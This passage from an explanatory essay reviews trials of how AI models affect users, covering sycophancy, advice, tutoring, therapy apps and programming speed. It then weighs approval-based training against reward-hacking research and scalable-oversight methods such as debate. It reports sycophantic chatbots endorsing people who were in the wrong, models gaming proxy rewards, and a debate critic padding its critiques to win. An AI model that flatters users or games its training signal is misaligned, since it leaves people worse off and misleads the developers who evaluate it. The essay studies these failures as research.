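An assistant retrained to offer the woman less sympathy might help her make peace with her sister, or she might stop using it. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different assistants, or to none, and recording both their opinion of the assistant and what happens to them. McCord gathered both kinds of evidence about Cabot's program, and several teams have now done so for AI.

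The comparison group determines what a trial can show. An assistant has harmed its users if they end up worse off than people who used none. If they end up worse off than people who used a different assistant, they may still have gained, but less than they could have. Approval training selects between responses, so a trial that compares two assistants tests whether approval is a good basis for that choice.

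### Quarrels and relationship problems

The best-known trials are in Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. The paper reports three single-session experiments with 2,405 Americans in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four. Participants read a single reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a quarrel from their own past, and the chatbot either took their side or disapproved.

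People who got the endorsing replies felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live chats, the first difference was about one point on a seven-point scale and the second about half a point. Both were larger in the imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those with an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the endorsing AI more and were more inclined to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair".

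The weak point in Cheng and colleagues' comparison is that it had no group that talked to a neutral AI or to no AI, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The half-point gap in willingness to make amends could therefore mean that the endorsing chatbot made people less willing, that the disapproving one made them more willing, or both. In the live chats, the researchers also did not establish who had been at fault, and a person with a justified grievance may be right to become surer of it.

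In a later experiment, 1,099 people considered conflicts after one conversation with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). The flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These measures differ from the ones in *Science*, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier trials, but it suggests that a good part of the earlier effect may have come from the disapproving chatbot arguing back.

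Hall and Hart (2026) compared a popular AI model with its usual settings to a chatbot that validated users' thinking and one that challenged it. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the study, 438 people each chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of the three. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one wrote longer messages, explained their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

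So a developer who asked "Did you enjoy this?" would prefer the validating chatbot, and one who asked "Did you learn anything?" would prefer the challenging one. Evaluators of staff training found a similar difference between enjoyment and usefulness. But the second question measures only whether people think they learned, and the Harvard physics students misjudged which lesson had taught them more. The trial shows that the challenging chatbot made people write and think more during the conversation, but not that their relationships went any better.

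### Advice over several weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few trials with repeated use. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants given a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, mostly about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical support could be harmful.

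The people with the flattering chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more determined to act on the advice. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social contact in real life, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the flattering chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

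They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt about as well understood by those people. Their intellectual humility was no different, and emotional well-being was similar with all three chatbots. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so it deserves less weight than a main outcome would.

The researchers suspect that friends and family seemed worse by comparison with the flattering chatbot. With the neutral chatbot, people felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the flattering one, the difference was 0.13 points. This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it, because the group without AI did not fill in the surveys between the first and the last.

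In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Many of them may therefore have known they were choosing pleasant company over better advice. A thumbs-up from such a person would be sincere, but a developer would be wrong to read it as a sign of good advice.

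In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues report randomised trials with 3,532 people in which they varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with its users. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them and more interested in having an AI companion. Developers can easily mistake this wish to return for enjoyment. The month of conversations brought no detectable gain in psychological or social health.

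*People readily follow personal advice from AI* describes a larger trial of ordinary advice by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute assigned 2,302 people in Britain to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. About 95% returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, and they were nearly as willing to follow it when the stakes were high. In the hobby group, 59.5% had followed some suggestion from the chatbot.

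Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was almost gone (−0.02 on a combined score, interval −0.07 to 0.04). Around 6 to 8% of people in each group had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so the average does not seem to hide a minority harmed by the advice.

The Institute's researchers also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about a point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. People in the hobby group who had followed a suggestion also answered about a point higher, and the average answers in the advice and hobby groups were indistinguishable, so the higher answers from people who followed the advice were not good evidence that it worked. As in the Melbourne debriefing trial, people's opinions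 were a reasonable guide to the effect once researchers compared them with a control group's.

In the trial, personal advice did no more for well-being than another pleasant conversation with the same AI, though both could have been better than no conversation. A filter also blocked the few harmful advice messages before anyone saw them, so the trial did not test the safety of GPT-4o as the public used it.

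### Choices with money at stake

Asking people how they feel is a poor way to learn what advice makes them do, so Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone. The final sample was 572 people, including those who served as human advisers.

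People thought far more highly of the AI than of the human advisers. If we picked one person advised by the AI and one advised by a human, the first would rate their adviser as more trustworthy about 74% of the time. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and shared more facts. But average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

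The trial was too small to rule out an effect. The interval for the difference in donations between AI advice and no advice runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more. An effect on donations would not by itself be a benefit or a harm to the donor, since nobody can say what the right amount was. The trial shows that people can greatly prefer one adviser to another without the preferred one having much more influence on what they do.

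The donation trial also helps with a dispute about flattery. Maier and colleagues criticise the Science paper for comparing AI mainly with Reddit, where people like to argue, though Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges. The donation trial put human advisers in the same position as the AI, and 87% of AI advisers affirmed what the person was inclined to do, compared with 47% of human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity every time. In conversation, it suggested giving about £37 on average, nearly the same as the human advisers did. The model evidently adapted its advice to the person it was talking to.

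Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides the best evidence in AI's favour among the trials of ordinary assistants. The trial, run in March 2026, had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing savings and giving money to a stranger. Before each decision they said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Some chatbots had instructions to be especially supportive.

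Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported what the person already thought. Even so, on tasks with a right answer, it made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than no chat did. Across all the tasks, it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The researchers had asked 249 experts to predict this effect, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

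One-sided advice can still help if it contains facts the person lacked, especially if they know to discount the flattery. Consistent with this, opinions moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and raised more opposing arguments. But moving closer together is not always an improvement. If a generous person and a selfish one choose more similar amounts to give a stranger, both may end up further from what they really want.

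The especially supportive chatbot did less to bring people together, and they also liked it slightly less: they rated it 0.07 points less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. They preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by a wider margin, 5.6 percentage points. In this trial, users favored a better model but not extra flattery.

This seems to conflict with the 54.6% who chose the flattering chatbot over the neutral and challenging versions, but the two studies compared different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had removed the validating phrases from their neutral version. People may like some agreement but tire of more. If so, training on approval would make an assistant agreeable but would not keep making it more flattering. The subject probably matters too, since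 few people who ask for help with a tax calculation need the chatbot to understand their feelings about it.

### Reasoning, learning and work

A chatbot can also mislead people without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this with a well-known puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to guess it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. After each guess, a chatbot showed another set of numbers that fitted the real rule.

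Suppose a player is trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. The rule is "even numbers", but the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two" while thinking the two rules equally likely. Of 100 possible sets of even numbers, ten also go up by two. An agreeable chatbot gives an example that fits the guess, 8, 10, 12. A random example is ten times as likely to be that set under the narrow rule, so a player who believes the example is random should now be 91% sure of the wrong answer. A second agreeable example raises this to 99%. If the examples really were random, nine out of ten would break the narrow rule, and the player would drop it after seeing one of those.

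Now suppose another player starts with the same even odds but guesses the broad rule, and the chatbot shows a random set of even numbers. On average, this player's belief in the narrow rule falls to 9%. The two players' beliefs still average 50%, exactly where they started. Batista and Griffiths prove this in general for people who reason correctly but wrongly assume that the chatbot's examples are unbiased. In symbols,

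$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0),$$

where $h$ is a possible rule, $d_0$ the first set of numbers and $d_1$ the chatbot's example. Each person becomes surer, but people as a group get no closer to the truth.

The experiment had much the same result. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% of people found the rule, and average confidence in their guesses rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. With random examples, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 57 points. More people dropped out of the random group, but not enough to explain the gap. The researchers measured people's confidence in their own answers but not their opinion of the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show which version they would have rated higher. No one attempted the puzzle without AI. The puzzle took about five minutes and nothing depended on the answer, so people may be more careful about beliefs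 that matter to them.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some pupils used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a control group had only their books. The plain chatbot improved practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without it, its users scored 17% lower than the control group, though they did not think they had learned less. Pupils with the hint-giving version did about as well as the control group but believed they had done better.

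A carefully designed AI tutor can improve learning, though. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class built around solving problems. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. This was a demanding comparison, because students in the earlier Harvard experiment had learned more from this kind of class than from a polished lecture. The researchers had supplied the tutor with worked solutions, so the results are evidence of what AI can do for students, not of what they get from an ordinary chatbot. The students were also tested soon after the lessons, so the study didn't measure how much they retained in the long term.

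In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested the sceptical view's assumption that people should be able to judge an assistant at work by comparing it with how they managed before. It had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but tasks had taken them 19% longer with AI.

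The programmers were used to working both with and without AI, but they did each task only once, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. Waiting for an AI to write code may also feel easier than writing it. The slowdown is out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that in a newer experiment, returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Neither estimate was statistically significant, and METR thought they probably understated the benefit because many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The programmers' optimism may now be justified, but the first trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time.

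### Mental health

The largest benefit in a long trial came from an app for people in distress. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe symptoms. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The other half had to wait six months for access.

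Access to the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations on average over the six months, which is within the range that studies report for psychotherapy. About 50% of the women with the app had at least moderate depression during the trial, compared with 62% of those without it. Severe symptoms became rarer, and the women slept better and missed less work. They were also more likely to see a therapist, but this explained at most 5% of the improvement.

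The researchers recorded how much the women used the app but did not report how satisfied they were with it. In the first week 82% of the women used it, but only 36% did after two months and 10% by the end. The benefits lasted even though use fell, and the women who improved most were not the heaviest users. A company that judged the app's quality by how often people used it would have wrongly concluded that it was failing. When the researchers gave a random half of the group another three months of access, those women used the app more but gained nothing further. The women may have stopped using it because they had learned what they needed.

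An assistant can therefore help people more than their approval suggests. Training it to keep people coming back could teach it to withhold help that would let them stop using it. But the women who drifted away from the app didn't necessarily dislike it, and many might have rated it well if anyone had asked.

A smaller trial did record users' opinions. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults four weeks with Therabot, a therapy chatbot, while another 104 waited for access. Depression and anxiety improved more in the Therabot group, and its members rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist.

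All these symptoms are self-reported, and people who know they are getting treatment may give more hopeful answers. Angelucci and colleagues checked for this by telling some participants what the study was meant to show, which did not make the effects larger. The cause of the improvement is less certain, because the Mexican app contained much besides AI conversation. Both trials compared a purpose-built product with nothing, whereas the British trial studied people who mostly weren't ill and compared a general assistant with another friendly chat. The good results for therapy apps are therefore compatible with the null result for everyday advice.

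### Opinion set against effect

The table sorts the results by whether people ended up better or worse off than the comparison group. "Worse" counts as harm only if the comparison group had no AI.

| Effect | Trial | People and length | Compared with | Users' opinion | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510; three minutes a task | No chat | More confident in their choices | More accurate answers |
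| Better | Angelucci and colleagues | 1,964; six months | No app | No rating; use fell steeply | Fewer symptoms |
| Better | Heinz and colleagues | 210; four weeks | Waiting list | Strong bond with the chatbot | Fewer symptoms |
| Better | Kestin and colleagues | 194; two lessons | Problem-solving class | More engaged | Learned more |
| No clear difference | UK AI Security Institute | 2,302; 20 minutes, then 2–3 weeks | Chat about hobbies | Found advice no more helpful | Similar well-being |
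| No clear difference | Maier and colleagues | 572; four minutes | Human adviser or none | Much preferred to human advisers | Similar donations |
| No clear difference | Kirk and colleagues | 3,532 in all; up to four weeks | Less relationship-seeking AI | Enjoyment fell, attachment grew | No gain in health |
| No clear difference | Bastani and colleagues, hints | About 1,000 in all; several lessons | No AI | Thought they did better | Similar exam scores |
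| Worse | Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | As above | No AI | Did not notice a loss | Lower exam scores |
| Worse | METR, 2025 | 16; 246 tasks | No AI | Felt faster | Slower work |
| Worse | Cheng and colleagues | 2,405; one session | Disapproving AI | Preferred the endorsing AI | Less willing to make amends |
| Worse | Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364; three weeks | Neutral AI | Preferred the flattering AI | Less satisfied with social contact |
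| Worse | Hall and Hart | 438; one conversation | Challenging AI | Preferred the validating AI | Felt they learned less |
| Worse | Batista and Griffiths | 557; five minutes | AI with random examples | No rating; more confident in their guess | Fewer found the rule |

People did worse than they would have without AI in only two rows, and neither involved an emotional subject. The pupils could check their practice answers and the programmers could run their code, but they couldn't see how much they would remember without help or how long the task would have taken without AI. This fits poorly with the task-dependent view, under which approval should be most reliable when answers are easy to check.

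The trials of flattery compared one AI with another, so at most they show that users missed a benefit. That is still a problem for approval training, because in the quarrels from Reddit, a developer who followed users' ratings would have picked the reply that left people less willing to apologise when they were in the wrong. The results from Conlon and Schwardmann count against this concern, as do those for the Harvard tutor, which people both enjoyed and learned from.

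Counting the table's rows doesn't show how often users prefer the worse response. Researchers studying flattery chose pairs of chatbots in which they expected approval and benefit to conflict, which is like choosing Scared Straight to represent all crime prevention. Everyday responses also differ in accuracy and clarity, and people's preferences about those are more likely to be sound. In three of the four favourable trials, experts had shaped what the AI did or how people used it, or part of the result came from questions with known answers.

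Most of these trials lasted minutes or weeks, whereas McCord found harm after thirty years. Many of their outcomes were also self-reported. People in the Science trials reported how willing they were to make amends, but nobody checked whether they called the other person. The exam scores, task times and puzzle answers are closer to the court records that McCord used, but they cover a small part of what people want from an assistant.

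In several trials, researchers also instructed the AI to flatter. These trials show how people respond to a flattering assistant, but not whether training on approval produces one. In the relationship and number-rule experiments, unmodified chatbots had much the same effects as those told to agree, and the flattering chatbot in the Science live chats endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do. But the unmodified and commercial models had been through many kinds of training, so these similarities don't show that training on approval caused their behavior.

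Testing that would require two copies of a model that differ only in how much they were trained on user approval. Liang and colleagues did something close to this with their shopping assistants, but the purchases were imaginary. None of the trials in the table varied the training.

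## How large the gap must be to matter

Measuring directly whether training on approval has done users more good than harm would require a trial that varies the training. Without one, we can still calculate how poorly approval would have to track what helps users, and on which tasks, for the harm to outweigh the good.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose people ask an assistant for several kinds of help. For each kind $i$, let $w_i$ be its share of use and $s_i$ its stakes, meaning how much one standard deviation of benefit is worth to the person. Let $m_i$ be how far training raises approval, in standard deviations, and $r_i$ the correlation between approval and benefit. By the selection formula for best-of-n, training changes benefit on that kind of task by $m_i r_i$ standard deviations, so the average effect per request is

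$$T = \sum_i w_i\, s_i\, m_i\, r_i.$$

Now take two kinds of request. Ordinary ones make up 95% of use and have a correlation of 0.5, while personal ones make up 5% and have a correlation of −0.3. If the developer trains equally hard on both, $m$ cancels out, and training does net harm only if

$$\frac{s_{\text{personal}}}{s_{\text{ordinary}}} > \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.475}{0.015} \approx 32.$$

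The table shows how this break-even ratio changes with the inputs, all of which are illustrative.

| Personal share of use | Correlation, ordinary requests | Correlation, personal requests | Personal stakes must exceed ordinary stakes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | −0.3 | 32 times |
| 1% | 0.5 | −0.3 | 165 times |
| 20% | 0.5 | −0.3 | 6.7 times |
| 5% | 0.1 | −0.3 | 6.3 times |
| 5% | 0.5 | −0.1 | 95 times |
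| 20% | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 0.5 | +0.1 | no ratio is enough |

A ratio of 32 may be smaller than it sounds. If a good answer to an ordinary request saves someone two minutes more than an average one, 32 times that is about an hour. Most personal conversations are worth much less than that, but if one in a hundred sways a decision worth a hundred hours, such as whether to change jobs, the average is already about an hour.

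The break-even ratio also falls if developers use approval mainly where they have no better training signal. If they rely mostly on verifiable rewards for ordinary requests, so that approval training is only a fifth as strong on those requests as on personal ones, the ratio drops from 32 to 6.3.

Conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and spirituality appear to belong in the risky group. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. A 2026 Anthropic study of personal guidance, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

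These percentages count conversations in which something looked wrong, so they can't be used as correlations. Most of the relationship conversations weren't flagged, and approval may track benefit well enough in those. If approval were misleading only in the 1 in 1,300 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, the stakes there would have to be about 2,200 times the ordinary ones for the gap to matter. If an ordinary request has two minutes of someone's time at stake, that is a little over 70 hours, which a person could easily lose to a delusion.

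The most important unknown is therefore the correlation for personal advice, especially whether it is negative. Nobody seems to have measured it. If it is +0.1, approval training does some good even there.

### When training changes the correlation

The calculation assumes that the correlations still hold after training, which they may not. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied simulations in which a measurable goal correlated with the real one until a system optimised for the measurable goal. In one, self-driving cars earned rewards for raising the average speed of traffic, though the real goal was to shorten everyone's commute. Among cars that drove much as people do, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. After the cars were trained for speed, commutes were longer than with human-like driving. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic control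 and blood sugar management, and when a language model was trained on a preference model's scores.

Laidlaw and colleagues count a case as reward hacking only if the trained system does worse on the real goal than the system it started from, which is also the zero point in the sum above. They prove that a penalty for departing from the starting system's behaviour can guarantee an improvement, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Knowing the correlation for relationship advice would therefore give a developer some idea of how hard they could safely train.

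It would be hopeless to demand no gap. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that if a system can behave in any way, including at random, only trivial cases guarantee that raising a substitute score never lowers the true one. Every useful substitute can therefore fail for some behavior, so a developer needs to know how likely training is to produce that behavior in the assistant.

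### Whether a net total is the right standard

The break-even ratio of 32 compares approval training with leaving the starting model alone, but developers have other options. Suppose another training signal, perhaps ratings given after the outcome, has a correlation of 0.45 with benefit on ordinary requests and 0.1 on personal ones. Approval is slightly better on the ordinary requests, by $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, and much worse on the personal ones, by $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$ times the stakes ratio. The alternative is better overall once personal requests matter more than about 2.4 times as much as ordinary ones. At ratios between 2.4 and 32, approval training improves on the starting model but does worse than the alternative.

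In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, the approval-trained assistant left people worse off on average than buying nothing would have, and much worse off than the assistant trained on hindsight ratings. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes another alternative, training a system against a set of plausible scores that correlate well enough with the real goal. This protects against more kinds of error than relying on one score.

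The total effect on users can also be positive while a few people bear all the harm, like the susceptible 2% of users in Williams and Carroll's simulations. In real conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis, in about 1 in 300, and disempowerment potential was more common the more vulnerable the user seemed. They saw evidence that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. At those rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 a day that led to false beliefs and 18,000 that led to such actions. Some of the affected users had ended relationships or lost money, and the time other people save on emails doesn't compensate them for that.

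One could instead require that no identifiable group end up worse off than under a feasible alternative. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) uses a similar group standard. Testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers. The Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, partly because parents never received the alerts they were supposed to get when testers discussed suicidal thoughts. It did not try to offset this failure against ChatGPT's help with homework.

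Such a standard would rule out nearly everything, including most medicines, if it applied to every individual. It makes more sense for groups that a developer can recognise and treat differently. If a model can learn to identify susceptible users, as Williams and Carroll's did, a developer could presumably use the same signs to protect them.

Some harms also can't be undone. The Decoder summarises a New York Times investigation that documented about 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. Nobody knows how many of these would have happened anyway, and among hundreds of millions of users some people will be in crisis every day. Releasing an update to see what happens is reasonable when the developer can withdraw it and users will recover, but when someone could die, the developer needs evidence about the update's effects before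 releasing it.

The sum also treats each user separately, so it misses harm that arises only because many people get the same advice. Suppose a million people each have £1,000 to invest in one of two equally good funds. If each asks a different adviser, and the advisers choose at random, the two funds will typically end up about £1 million apart. If everyone asks one assistant that slightly prefers the first fund, and everyone follows its advice, the funds will be £1 billion apart. No single investor got bad advice, but putting a billion pounds into one fund can push up the prices of its holdings and make a later fall more damaging. Human advisers also make the same mistakes as each other, but rarely all at once.

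### Work that people cannot judge

The correlation for ordinary requests will probably fall as the work gets longer and requires more expertise. A rater can tell whether a paragraph about house-training a puppy makes sense, but might not notice a mistake on page 31 of a tax plan. If that correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and requests with a correlation of −0.3 grow from 5% to 20% of use, the break-even ratio falls from 32 to 2.7.

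Researchers are trying to prevent this by using AI to help people judge AI, an approach known as scalable oversight. The most practical results concern fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini. They were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker's confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

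Giving the same people the evidence that the AI had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, with nearly 30% fewer errors than the AI made alone. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence worked less well, because they followed the AI too readily. As people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. A company would therefore have to keep retesting its raters' tools.

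Some attempts have gone less well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people using a structured method of assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model, even though the second study let them search the internet for as long as they needed. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

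Raters who know nothing about a subject may do better by listening to an argument. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. In one condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. In another, a person could question a single copy that argued for one answer, right or wrong. The researchers treat the second condition as a stand-in for ordinary approval training.

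The single adviser did not help, as accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. But based on the percentages, the debate condition had only about 90 judges, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 68%, and the judges may still have done little better than guessing. They started so low partly because, by design, about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. Combining several people's votes, weighted by each person's confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

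Under the formula that links correlations to choices, debate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24 and weighted voting to about 0.46. The conversion is rough because these questions had one right and one wrong answer, but it suggests that such methods could restore much of a lost correlation. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. Replacing the people with AI judges also gave no reliable gain. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

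Better judgment is useful for training only if the judge stays reliable while a model learns to please it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics to convince a weaker AI judge that had no access to the correct answers. The judge's scores kept rising, but the model's answers eventually got worse. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its gains.

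The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on correct answers instead of using a judge. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap. Debate's stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because without known answers a developer can't tell when to stop training.

In early debate runs, the critic learned to win by writing long critiques, because length impressed the judge. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly.

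Another line of research uses experts who each know only part of the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) relies on the fact that a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can rule out heart disease. In a simple case, an AI chooses among $K$ diagnoses and the specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If the AI's choice is the one ruled out in a fraction $q$ of cases, its accuracy is

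$$1 - (K-1)\,q.$$

With four possible diagnoses and $q = 10\%$, the AI is right 70% of the time, even though nobody identified a correct diagnosis. The method measures average accuracy well, but a single ruled-out answer is weak evidence of whether a particular response is right.

So the research modestly narrows the gap for questions that have a right answer. A critic can point to a wrong step in a proof or a false claim about a drug. But when the woman is deciding whether to move to another city, two AIs can argue both sides well and leave her no better able to judge. Developers also don't seem to use the methods much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes no documented case of a leading lab using such methods in production.

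### How a developer could measure the gap

Medical regulators deal with a similar problem. Finding out whether a cancer drug prolongs life takes years, so companies would rather measure whether tumours shrink. *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011), from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), proposed a rule for when to trust such a substitute. Researchers take many randomised trials that recorded both measures and check whether the drugs with larger effects on the substitute also had larger effects on survival. If the analysis is highly reliable, a correlation of 0.85 or more between the two effects makes the substitute valid, 0.7 or less makes it invalid, and anything in between leaves its validity unclear.

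A developer could do the same with approval. It would randomly assign users to pairs of model versions, record approval and a measured outcome for each version, and check whether the versions that gained more approval also improved the outcome more. Each pair gives one point on the graph. If 20 comparisons give a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, even when every point is measured precisely. With 100 comparisons, it narrows to about 0.34 to 0.63. Drug companies rarely have that many trials. Buch and Schönstein (2025), in *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, found by simulation that five trials of 1,000 patients each would usually be too few to meet IQWiG's standard of proof unless the drug worked extremely well. Both work for a drug company, which has an interest in looser rules, but the statistical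 difficulty is real. An AI company that constantly compares versions could collect enough comparisons much more easily, if it recorded outcomes.

Approval would fail IQWiG's standard for evidence of benefit at every correlation in the break-even table. A correlation of 0.5 is still good enough to train on, but at that level, people liking a new version more is a poor basis for announcing that it helps them. The version people prefer is the more beneficial one about 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 75% and 82% at IQWiG's two cut-offs, 0.7 and 0.85.

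IQWiG also warns that a substitute that works for one disease or treatment may not work for another. Similarly, good results on coding would not validate approval for relationship advice, and a new AI model might need a new test. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, for example, users' immediate ratings tracked the value of their decisions when they talked to the assistant trained on hindsight, but had no significant relationship to it when they talked to the one trained on immediate ratings. The questions were the same, and only the assistant's training differed.

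Randomised comparisons with recorded outcomes are the best way to place a task on the scale, but later ratings cost less and suit tasks where a bad result is obvious. Expert audits suit tasks where a professional can see a mistake that the user can't. For example, a developer could have pharmacists judge a few hundred pairs of answers about medicines and compare their choices with those of ordinary raters. If the two groups agreed no more often than chance, approval would be useless for those questions, however many ratings the developer collected.

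### Thresholds and measures in use

No developer or public body appears to have set a limit on the gap between approval and benefit. Such rules are rare even in medicine. Buch and Schönstein write that IQWiG is the only European body of its kind with numerical thresholds for substitute measures.

After the flattering 2025 update, OpenAI promised to block launches over a model's behaviour. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* also reports this promise, which doesn't specify how much flattery would be too much. In its own account of the episode, OpenAI said it treats its automated tests "as a proxy for how useful our model is". Those tests are substitutes too, and would need the same kind of validation.

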